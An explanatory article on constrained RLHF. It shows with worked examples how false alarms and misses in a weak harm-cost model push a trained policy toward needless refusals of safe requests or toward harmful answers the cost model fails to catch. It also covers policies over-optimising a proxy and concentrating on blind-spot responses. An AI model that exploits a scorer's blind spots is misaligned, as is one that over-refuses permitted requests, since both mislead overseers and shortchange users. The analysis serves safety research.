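# How errors in a weak harm-cost model shift the balance between refusal and compliance in constrained RLHF

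## How constrained RLHF turns an estimate of harm into a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harm in its answers within a set limit. One additional model scores each answer for helpfulness, and another scores it for harm. During training, a penalty on the harm score grows or shrinks until the average harm score meets the limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to language models from safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents, such as robots, that have to limit accidents while they learn.

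Constrained RLHF limits a harm score that a separate model estimates. If that model is less capable than the one it grades, some of its estimates will be wrong, and training will then penalize safe answers or fail to penalize dangerous ones.

### Ordinary RLHF

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, written π, because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Training starts from a *reference model* that can already follow instructions. In the core loop described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a *reward model* scores each whole response, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

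The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards text that scores well for bad reasons. Lambert mentions long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare words that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model. Training therefore subtracts a charge for departing from the reference model. This is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

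$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence.

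### Scores from comparisons

The reward model learns from human choices. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects those choices to scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. To fit the model, developers usually take a language model, attach a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise the average loss, −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the response the annotator chose and y_r is the one the annotator rejected. The loss is small when chosen responses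 score well above rejected ones.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This is fine for helpfulness, because training only requires the responses' scores relative to each other, but a limit on harm needs a fixed zero. In the slides for their conference talk, *Safe RLHF* (2024), Dai and colleagues give this as the reason comparisons alone cannot produce a usable harm score. Their annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the harm model learned to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

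Asking annotators for one overall judgment makes them weigh help against harm themselves. Dai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". One reply declines and mentions the legal risks, while another sets out a plan. The second follows the instruction more completely but the first is safer, so an annotator who must pick one winner has to decide which standard matters more, and different annotators will decide differently. The recorded choice doesn't show how they decided. With two separate questions, each answer reflects only one standard, and the developer decides later how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm.

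Constrained RLHF thus has two learned scores. The reward model's score, r(x, y), measures helpfulness. The *cost model*'s score, the *estimated cost* ĉ(x, y), measures harm, with higher values meaning more harm. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, distinguish such a learned score from the unknown function it estimates. That function, c\*(x, y), is the *true harm*, the score that a fully informed judge would give.

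### From a limit to a penalty

A developer could combine the two scores with a fixed weight, subtracting, say, twice the estimated cost from the reward. The right weight is hard to know in advance, though, and it changes as the policy changes. Constrained RLHF has the developer choose a *budget* d instead, the highest average estimated cost that is acceptable, and leaves the weight to the training process. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the problem in this form:

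$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\hat c(x,y)] \le d$$

The averages are over prompts and the policy's responses to them. Other papers require a safety score to stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign of ĉ flipped.

A limit on the average score is looser than a limit on each response. Dai and colleagues began with the stricter version, which required every response to every prompt to score zero or below, but gave it up because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce it. Under the average version, nine responses that score −1 and one that scores +8 average −0.1, which is within a budget of zero. Refusing is an easy way to lower the average, and only the reward term discourages it. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*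 (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) points out that, if usefulness is ignored, a policy can easily satisfy the constraint by declining potentially unsafe requests.

To solve the problem, training moves the constraint into the objective as a penalty. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \lambda\,\hat c(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda d, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

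The new quantity λ is the *multiplier*. It sets how many points of reward one point of estimated cost is worth. The policy changes so as to make L larger, while λ changes so as to make L smaller. The slope of L with respect to λ is the budget minus the average estimated cost, so stepping downhill gives a short rule, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) presents as the standard template for constrained reinforcement learning:

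$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \text{step} \times (\text{average estimated cost} - d)\big)$$

λ rises when the average exceeds the budget, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls when the average is below the budget. λ cannot fall below zero, because a negative value would reward harm. Training for the first models produced by this method, named Beaver, used a variant of the rule that updates the logarithm of λ.

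Chittepu and colleagues derive the best policy for each fixed λ and show that its average estimated cost never rises as λ rises. This is why the adjustment works, and it also means that an idealised run can settle only where λ is zero and the average is within budget, or where λ is positive and the average equals the budget exactly. The *operating point* is the mix of refusals, safe helpful answers and harmful answers at which training settles. The budget alone does not determine it, because very different mixes can have the same average estimated cost.

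*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the multiplier as a feedback controller, with the measured cost as its input and the cost limit as its target. A thermostat works the same way, and if its sensor is mounted above a radiator, it will hold the sensor at twenty degrees while the room stays cold. Similarly, if a cost model overestimates harm, training brings the measured cost down to the limit but makes the policy more cautious than the real level of harm warrants.

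The comparison also explains why λ can swing too far even when the cost model makes no errors. The rule adds up past excesses, so λ keeps rising while the average is over budget and may be higher than necessary by the time the average reaches the budget. Stooke and colleagues attribute the overshoot and oscillation of Lagrangian training to this accumulation. A burst of refusals in the middle of a run may therefore come from a temporary swing in λ rather than an error in the cost model.

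### One round of training

Implementations differ in detail, and some update the multiplier before the policy. A typical round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy generates a response to each.
3. The reward model scores every response for helpfulness, and the cost model scores it for harm.
4. The program compares the probability that the policy assigned to each response with the probability under the reference model, which gives the KL penalty.
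5. An optimisation algorithm makes responses with a high net score, r − λĉ less the KL penalty, more likely and the others less likely.
6. The program averages the cost scores and moves λ. With a step of 0.1, a budget of zero and an average of 0.4, λ goes from 1 to 1.04.

The cost model's score in step 3 is the only information about harm in this loop, and no person reads the responses while it runs. Dai and colleagues did have people label fresh responses, and fitted new cost models to those labels, but only between rounds of training.

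The loop uses that score in step 5, where it affects the response that received it, and in step 6, where it affects λ and, through λ, the penalty on every other response. If the cost model scores every response one point too high, the error cancels out in step 5, where only the candidates' relative scores matter. But it raises the average in step 6 by one point, so λ rises until the policy meets a limit one point tighter than the developer chose. Most errors are less uniform and affect both steps.

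### False alarms and misses

A *false alarm* is a safe response that the cost model scores as harmful. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer, and the policy gives the correct command. A cost model that reacts to the word "kill" might give this answer a cost of +2, when an informed judge would give it −1. Say the answer earns a reward of 3, while a refusal earns 0.5 and has a cost of −1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the answer still scores higher at λ = 0.5, by 2 to 1, but at λ = 1 the refusal scores higher, by 1.5 to 1. With the correct cost, the answer would score higher at λ = 1, by 4 to 1.5.

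A *miss* is a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe. For example, a user asks for a stronger bathroom cleaner, and the policy suggests mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. The response has no violent words and reads like any other household tip. If the cost model scores it −1, training treats it as a helpful answer and adds a bonus for safety. The score also lowers the batch's average cost, which lets λ fall and slightly reduces the penalty for harm that the cost model does detect.

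False alarms and misses are errors in the cost model's scores, while over-refusal and unsafe compliance are behaviours of the policy. *Over-refusal* means declining requests that are safe to answer; Wachi and colleagues call harmless but unhelpful replies exaggerated safety behaviours. *Unsafe compliance* means answering a request in a way that does real harm. False alarms will often produce over-refusal and misses will often produce unsafe compliance, but this is a hypothesis about training and does not follow from the definitions. An error on a response that the policy never generates has no effect on the loop, while an error on a common one can move λ and change behaviour on unrelated prompts.

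A model can refuse a safe request for reasons other than a bad cost model. Lambert reproduces a real exchange in which an early chat model, asked about killing a Linux process, declined to help harm a process "or any other living being". He warns against blaming the training method for such replies. The guidelines behind the training data also matter, as do deployment settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation).

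### What makes a cost model weak

A cost model is *weak* when it is less capable than the policy it scores, so the same cost model can be adequate for one policy and weak for a more capable one. The simplest reason is size, because a model with far fewer parameters than the policy may not be able to represent what separates a harmful answer from a harmless one on the same subject, however many labels it learns from. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al.) had no such gap, since its cost model and policy started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

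A policy can also learn more pharmacology than its cost model and give doses that the cost model cannot check. Such a cost model might flag every answer that names a dose, or pass every answer that sounds professional. Its weakness alone therefore does not predict whether false alarms or misses will dominate.

A cost model can also be weak because its training data is old. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge new responses from their latest model in each round, so the cost model was trained on the kind of text it would have to score. Reusing a published cost model is much cheaper, but its labels may be out of date. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm signal from a Beaver cost model whose labels date from 2023. That cost model is old but not small relative to the policy, which has 70 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the cost model. If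 a developer used it to train a current large model, it would be both old and small relative to the policy.

Even fresh data goes out of date during a training run. The cost model learned from responses that earlier versions of the policy produced, and training then moves the policy towards responses with low estimated cost. Some of these are safe, while others are harmful responses whose cost the model underestimates. Training makes both kinds more common because the net score doesn't distinguish between them. Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimisation, in which optimising a proxy objective improves the real one for a while and then makes it worse. A cost model's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore an uncertain guide to its accuracy on the responses the policy has learned to give.

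## A worked example in which the true harm is known

This small example uses invented numbers, including the true harm of each response, because nobody can check a real cost model against the true harm of everything a policy might write. A formula gives the policy that optimizes the training objective. Changing one of the cost model's scores at a time then shows how each kind of error affects refusals and harm.

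### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

Take one prompt and hold λ fixed. Write s(y) = r(y) − λĉ(y) for the net score of response y. The term λd in the Lagrangian does not depend on the policy, so the policy has to maximise

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,s(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

with probabilities that sum to 1. Chittepu and colleagues handle that last condition with an extra multiplier η and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

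$$s(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \eta = 0$$

So the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) equals s(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda\hat c(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda\hat c(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

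A zero derivative might mark something other than a maximum, but substituting the formula back into F settles the matter:

$$F(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_λ coincide, so no other policy does as well as π_λ. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already derived the same formula for safety constraints in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, where they use it to calculate λ before training starts.

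Under the formula, a one-point lead in net score multiplies a response's odds against another by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and nearly 3,000 when β is 0.125. If two responses have the same reward and estimated cost, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, however large λ is.

As λ rises, the average estimated cost under π_λ falls at a rate equal to the variance of the estimated cost among the policy's responses, divided by β. A program can therefore find λ by bisection. If λ = 0 already meets the budget, the program uses that value. Otherwise it picks a range for λ, computes the average estimated cost at the midpoint, keeps the half in which that average crosses the budget, and repeats.

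### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. The reference model is equally likely to refuse (reward 0, harm 0), give a careful answer about a plunger and a single commercial product (reward 1, harm 0), or recommend mixing two drain cleaners, which can give off toxic gas (reward 2, harm 1). The third response earns the highest reward because it appears to be the fastest fix. Let β be 1 and the harm budget 0.05. Because harm is either 0 or 1, this budget allows up to 5% of responses to be harmful when the cost model is correct.

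With no constraint, the three responses have weights 1, e and e², and the harmful one takes 67% of the total. With a correct cost model its weight becomes e^(2−λ), and its share has to come down to 5%:

$$\frac{e^{2-\lambda}}{1 + e + e^{2-\lambda}} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{2-\lambda} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}(1+e) \approx 0.196 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 3.6$$

The refusal and the careful answer share the other 95% in the ratio 1 to e.

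We now introduce one error at a time. In the false alarm, the cost model scores the careful answer at 0.2 instead of 0. In the miss, it scores the harmful answer at 0.2 instead of 1.

| Cost model | λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average estimated cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no constraint) | 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | – | 1.58 |
| Correct | 3.6 | 26% | 69% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
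| False alarm: careful answer scored 0.2 | 10.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.02% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Miss: harmful answer scored 0.2 | 8.9 | 20% | 55% | 25% | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The false alarm triples the refusals. A policy that always gave the careful answer would have an average estimated cost of 0.2, four times the budget, so careful answers can make up at most a quarter of the responses and refusals must make up the rest. The harmful answer also nearly disappears, because λ has risen to 10.5 and the cost model still assigns that answer a cost of 1. A false alarm of 0.05, equal to the budget, would raise refusals only from 26% to 31%, while one of 0.1, twice the budget, would raise them to 50%.

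If each harmful answer adds only 0.2 to the total estimated cost, an average budget of 0.05 per answer allows 25% of answers to be harmful. True harm is then five times what the developer allowed, even though the average estimated cost equals the budget.

λ more than doubled in both cases, so a high λ does not show which error is present, or even that there is one, since a tight budget has the same effect. It may seem odd that a miss should raise λ when the immediate effect of a lower score is to lower the average. But the policy responds to the lower score too. At the old λ of 3.6, the harmful answer would now cost it only 0.7 points of net score, and its share would grow to 49%. The average estimated cost would then be 0.098, about twice the budget, and λ has to rise to bring it down. This goes on only up to a point. λ peaks at about 9.2 when the cost model scores the harmful answer 0.16.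 At a score of 0.1, λ is 6.9 and half of all responses are harmful. Below about 0.075 the unconstrained policy already meets the budget, so λ is zero and the constraint does nothing.

Average reward does distinguish the two errors. It falls from 0.79 under the correct cost model to 0.25 with the false alarm, and rises to 1.05 with the miss. In a real run, though, a developer has no correct cost model and so wouldn't have the 0.79 baseline. A miss would look like an unusually successful run, within budget and more helpful than expected.

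### A blind spot

An error on a response that the reference model rarely gives looks much less worrying. Suppose the fourth response recommends the same dangerous mixture by brand name, without naming any chemical. Its reward is 2 and its true harm is 1, but the cost model scores it 0. It falls in a *blind spot*, a recognisable kind of harmful response that the cost model consistently misses. The reference model gives it with probability 0.001 and each of the other three with probability 0.333.

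On responses from the reference model, the error is almost invisible. It changes the average cost by 0.001, and a test set of 1,000 such responses has a 37% chance of containing no example at all. What the policy does with it depends on β:

| β | λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer, detected | Harmful answer, blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 25% | 69% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.5% | 80% | 5% | 13% |
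| 0.125 | 1.1 | under 0.01% | 9.5% | 5% | 85% |

The average estimated cost is 0.05 in every row, while the true harm rises from 0.06 to 0.90. The blind-spot answer's net score is one point higher than the careful answer's, but the careful answer is initially 333 times as likely. The blind-spot answer becomes the more likely of the two once e^(1/β) exceeds 333, which happens when β falls below 0.17. Making the blind-spot answer ten times rarer at the start lowers that threshold only to 0.12, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the initial odds.

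Tightening the budget does not help. With β at 0.125, a budget of zero would eliminate the harmful answer that the cost model detects, but most of the freed probability would go to the harmful answer it misses, raising that answer's probability from 85% to 90%. A developer who watched only λ and the average cost would see nothing unusual. The problem is visible in the KL divergence from the reference model, which is 5.6 in the last row, compared with 0.9 for the same β without the blind spot.

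Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse nearly the same situation for ordinary reward scores. Their base model produces bad outputs with a small total probability ε, and a judge overrates each of them. The judge's average error is of order ε, yet the trained policy concentrates on the bad outputs as the KL penalty weakens. Human labels on ordinary outputs rarely cover these bad outputs, so correcting the judge with those labels leaves its error in place. *PoEM* (2026) warns of a similar problem in predicting training outcomes from a calibration set, because one rare exploit missing from the set can dominate the prediction error without changing the measure of fit. The theoretical point goes back at least to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which argues that a KL penalty alone does not prevent over-optimisation where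 the data cover some responses poorly.

Knowing the true average cost would not fix a cost model that misses a harm either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a two-action example in which the unsafe action has reward 1 and true cost 1, the safe action has 0 for both, and the learned cost is 0 for both actions. Even if the training program updates λ from the true cost, no finite λ moves the policy away from the unsafe action. λ keeps rising, but the penalty is λ times the learned cost, so it stays at 0 for both actions.

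The blind-spot answer spreads only because its reward is higher than the careful answer's. With a reward of 1 instead of 2, its share would stay under 0.3% at all three values of β. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) provide support for this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, with an experiment that selects responses without any training. They drew up to 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and returned the remaining one with the highest reward score. With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned responses that a separate classifier labelled harmful rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With a newer reward model, it fell to 6.8% on the same responses and with the same filter. The damage from a cost model's misses therefore depends partly on how the reward model ranks the responses that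 get through.

### Changes of scale and uniform shifts

If a cost model wrongly doubles every score, the policy doesn't change as long as the developer also doubles the budget, because λ halves and the product λĉ stays the same. The units of a cost model are therefore arbitrary. But if the developer keeps the budget at 0.05, doubled scores allow only 2.5% of responses to be harmful, and halved scores allow 10%.

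The cost model's error in the three-response example therefore amounted to a change of scale, because only one response had any cost. A budget of 0.01 would have corrected for it. Adjusting the budget does not work when the model scores some harmful answers correctly and others too low, and no budget can correct for a harmful answer scored at zero.

Adding the same error to every harm score has the same effect as changing the budget. If every score is 0.03 too high, the policy behaves as if the budget were 0.02 instead of 0.05. Harmful answers fall from 5% to 2%, and refusals rise by less than one percentage point. If every score is 0.03 too low, the constraint allows 8% harmful answers.

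When the shift exceeds the budget, no policy can meet it, because even a refusal scores too high. λ then rises without limit, or up to whatever cap the developer has set. In the example, the refusal and the careful answer still have equal cost scores, so they keep their ratio of 1 to e, and refusals level off at 27% of responses. But if refusals score just 0.02 below careful answers and λ has reached 200, the gap lowers the careful answer's net score by four points relative to the refusal's, and 95% of responses are refusals. A learned cost model will seldom give the two kinds of response exactly equal scores, so an infeasible budget is dangerous in practice even though the shift alone does not cause refusals.

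λ can also become very large before the budget is strictly impossible. Chittepu and colleagues computed λ for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing among 20 responses to each prompt. λ was zero at a budget of −3, 0.6 at −4, 1.7 at −4.25 and 17.4 at −4.5, and at −5 the model had no way to comply. Near that edge, a cost model that scored every response a quarter of a point too high would have multiplied λ by ten.

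Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the policy to be safer than the reference model by a set margin. Any shift then cancels, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. They also prove that small errors on reference responses cause proportionally small violations, but the blind spot shows that the constant of proportionality can be large when β is small.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) gives the general rule for where λ settles. The bias is the average estimated cost minus the true average, measured on the policy's own responses. If λ settles between zero and its cap, the true average equals the budget minus the bias. If the bias makes the budget unreachable, λ goes to the cap, and if it makes the budget trivially easy to meet, λ goes to zero. The miss in the example fits this rule, with a bias of −0.2 and a true harm of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25.

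The rule determines the true harm but not the refusal rate. A uniform shift of just under 0.05 reduces harmful answers to 0.015%, with refusals at 27%. The false alarm on the careful answer produces the same bias and the same 0.015% of harmful answers, but refusals are at 75%. A developer who measured a cost model's bias would know how much harm to expect, but to predict refusals they would also need to know which responses the errors affect.

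Han tested the rule by distorting a scorer during Lagrangian training of a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The scorer returned a probability p of harmful assistance, and Han replaced it with p^0.3, which inflates the scores, or p^3, which deflates them. Neither changes the ranking of responses. Training had one budget for harm on prompts already labelled harmful and another for refusals on benign prompts, and Han distorted the scores for both. A language model not used in training judged the results on new prompts.

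With deflated scores, the harm multiplier returned to zero in all three runs, and 12.2% of responses to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 7.5% with the original scores. This was no better than training without a budget. With inflated scores, both multipliers rose to the cap of 10, and 7.1% of responses to adversarial prompts were harmful. Over-refusal rose only slightly, from 3% with the original scores to 5% with inflated scores, or two more refusals among 100 benign queries, though Han reports the inflated-score figure for only one run.

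The first result confirms the example's prediction for a severe miss. The second is only weak evidence about over-refusal under a single cost constraint, because Han applied the harm penalty only to prompts with a harmful label and penalised refusals on the benign ones directly. The distortions are also simpler than the errors of a weak cost model, which would get the ranking wrong too.

An error that Han did not introduce made the refusal budget infeasible. A second scorer, a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, estimated an average refusal probability of 0.18 on benign prompts, where the true rate was 0.02. The refusal budget was 0.10, so no policy could meet it. The refusal multiplier rose to almost 3, putting needless pressure on the policy not to refuse. Under that pressure, the harm budget lowered the rate of harmful responses only to 11.9%, from 13.1% with no budget. After Han used a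 few hundred labelled responses to correct the average level of both kinds of score, the rate fell to 6.1%.

### One multiplier for every prompt

So far the budget has applied to a single prompt, but constrained RLHF uses one budget and one λ for all prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that λ would need to be tuned separately for each prompt, which is impractical.

Suppose half the prompts are about drains, with the false alarm of 0.2 on the careful answer, and half are about another topic with the same three kinds of response and correct scores. The joint budget is 0.05, and the bisection now gives λ ≈ 6.2. On drains the policy refuses 55% of the time, less than the 75% it would reach if all the prompts were about drains, because the other topic uses little of the budget. The same λ applies to the other topic, where it would otherwise be 3.6, although the scores there are correct.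 Harmful answers on that topic fall from 5% to 0.4%, and refusals rise by only one percentage point, because refusals and careful answers both have zero cost.

The error also increases refusals on prompts that the cost model scores correctly. Suppose even a careful answer to a question about medicine doses carries a small real risk, which the cost model correctly scores at 0.2. If such questions are too rare to affect the average, the common topics determine the λ that applies to them. The policy refuses 40% of these questions at λ = 3.6 and 55% at λ = 6.2. The increase occurs entirely because the cost model overestimates the harm of answers about drains, so someone investigating the extra refusals would find nothing wrong with its scores for medical answers.

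A miss spreads in a similar way. If the cost model scores the harmful drain answer 0.2 and scores the second topic correctly, λ settles at 4.9. On drains, 43% of answers are harmful, compared with 25% when drains had their own budget, because the second topic's low scores bring down the average that the budget limits. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of offsetting "safety compensation". Harmful answers on the second topic fall to 1.5%. So a miss on one topic can make the policy more dangerous there and more cautious elsewhere, and a single overall figure for refusals or harm would hide both changes.

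### What the example leaves out

The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain one reason in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. As the policy and λ adjust to each other in turn, they can circle the solution. Their average over the run is then close to the solution, but the final policy, which is the one a developer deploys, is not. Han's runs lasted 80 steps, and under the tightest budget, 0.05, the estimated harm was still 0.09 at the end and λ was still rising. In an ordinary run, λ rose to 2.0 and then fell to 1.4. Holding λ at 2 throughout gave about the same harm as training with the budget, while holding it at 1.4 gave no improvement over training without one. The final λ of a short run is therefore a poor guide to the penalty that shaped the policy.

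The penalty may not affect the policy at all. Han used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates several responses to a prompt and compares each with the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of net scores within the group. When the reward and the penalty used the same score, every difference between net scores on Han's harmful prompts was proportional to 1 + λ, so the division cancelled λ. λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm stayed no lower than without a budget.

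The example also leaves out sampling noise. It uses exact averages, whereas a training program estimates them from a limited number of responses. Chittepu and colleagues bound the resulting error in λ. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts and of responses per prompt, but one of its terms grows exponentially as β falls, for much the same reason that the blind spot does. Sampling also affects what the policy can learn, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. With 20 responses to a prompt, the chance that the blind-spot answer appears at all is about 2%. A short run might never generate it, and the formula would then overstate the danger. A longer run, or one with many similar prompts, is more likely to generate it.

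Finally, the example assumes that training can change the probability of each response separately. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so a penalty on one answer about drain cleaners will probably make similar answers less likely too, including careful ones and perhaps the answer in the blind spot. This could soften the effect of a miss or widen the effect of a false alarm. The formula can't be used to predict which, because it has no term for similarity between responses.

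## The Beaver models: the first Safe RLHF system

Dai and colleagues at Peking University trained the three Beaver models in succession. They were the first language models trained under a harm budget enforced with a learned cost model. Beaver-v1 started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA-7B, and each later Beaver started from the one before. Alpaca was suitable because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, which lets annotators compare them. Their judgments have to serve as the measure of true harm.

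### Labels first, then rankings

The annotators followed a two-stage procedure that Ji, Liu and colleagues had developed for a related dataset in *BeaverTails* (2023). They first checked each question and its answer, as a pair, against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and controversial politics. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A question about shoplifting can therefore belong to a safe pair if the answer discourages the theft. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harm.

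The safety rule favours caution, because a flag in any one of the 14 harm categories is enough to label a pair unsafe. If annotators wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pairs in each category, independently across categories, they would label about 13% of harmless pairs unsafe. A cost model that learned those labels perfectly would still classify some harmless pairs as unsafe.

Dai and colleagues report that annotators agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The safety figure probably refers to the harm rankings. In their own data, Ji and colleagues found 81.68% agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label but only 60.91% on which answer was more harmful. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, 66.53% agreement means each is right about 79% of the time. A cost model tested against such rankings is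 unlikely to score much higher than 79% unless it has also learned mistakes the annotators share.

### A cost score with a fixed zero

The cost model learns from the rankings and the labels together. Let y_h be the response that the annotator ranked as more harmful and y_l the other one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat c(y_h)-\hat c(y_l)\big)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_h\,\hat c(y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,\hat c(y_l)\big)\big]$$

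The ranking term on the left is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss. The classification term on the right depends on the sign of each score, which sets zero as the border between safe and unsafe. A safe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its score is −2 and 2.13 if its score is +2.

Dai and colleagues justify the combination by imagining a response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labeling a real response "unsafe" then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one, so both terms follow the same model of human choice. Under this model, σ(ĉ) is roughly the cost model's estimate of the chance that an annotator would call the response unsafe, which is 50% at a score of 0 and about 5% at −3. It is not exact because the ranking term also influences the scores.

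In an ablation, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the first round's harm rankings alone. It correctly predicted 69.5% of the rankings but only 55.4% of the safety labels. The costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Training on the safety labels as well raised accuracy on both, to 74.47% for the rankings and 95.62% for the labels.

### The rule for λ

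In the Beaver runs the training program updates the multiplier through its logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-d)$$

Here c̄_k is a moving average of the cost model's scores at step k, α is a step size and d is the budget. Dai and colleagues require the average cost plus a constant to be at most zero, so their d is the budget with its sign reversed. They set the budget at 0 for Beaver-v1 and at −3 for Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In their conference slides, they describe the constant as a way to "overshoot" the constraint. With a budget of −3, responses that are only just safe on average don't meet the constraint.

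The moving average smooths out chance differences between batches but leaves any consistent error in place. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ change much more slowly when it is small. For small steps, the change in λ is roughly α times λ squared times the excess cost. Suppose the average stays one point over budget and α is 0.04, the value for the second and third rounds. At λ = 1, a single step raises λ by 4%. At λ = 0.1, it raises λ by only 0.4%, and λ would need about 225 steps to get back to 1. A rise caused by false alarms therefore accelerates, but if a period of misses drives λ down, the penalty can stay weak long after the cost model has begun to detect the harm.

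The program also divides the net score by 1 + λ, so the reward and the estimated cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and the cost has 86% of the weight at λ = 6. The weight on cost never exceeds 1, so a very large λ can't magnify tiny cost differences as it did in the worked example. Instead, it makes the reward almost irrelevant, and training then minimizes the estimated cost as far as the KL penalty allows.

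Dai and colleagues plot λ and the moving average of the cost over about 300 steps of the first round. The λ axis runs from 0 to 6 and the cost axis from −6 to 2. They cite the plot as evidence that λ is smaller once the policy meets the constraint, which is how the rule should behave. But both curves depend on the cost model's scores, so the plot can't show whether those scores were right.

### How accurate the cost model was

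The team trained a new cost model in each round and tested it on labelled responses it had not seen. The share of unsafe responses in the table comes from the published counts of response pairs. The last column is the accuracy a model would reach on a mix with that share of unsafe responses by calling every response safe.

| Round | Budget | Unsafe responses in the labelled pairs | Ranking accuracy | Safety classification accuracy | Accuracy of calling everything safe |
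|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 51% | 74.47% | 95.62% | 49% |
| 2 | −3 | 30% | 76.07% | 84.54% | 70% |
| 3 | −3 | 11% | 74.17% | 85.88% | 89% |

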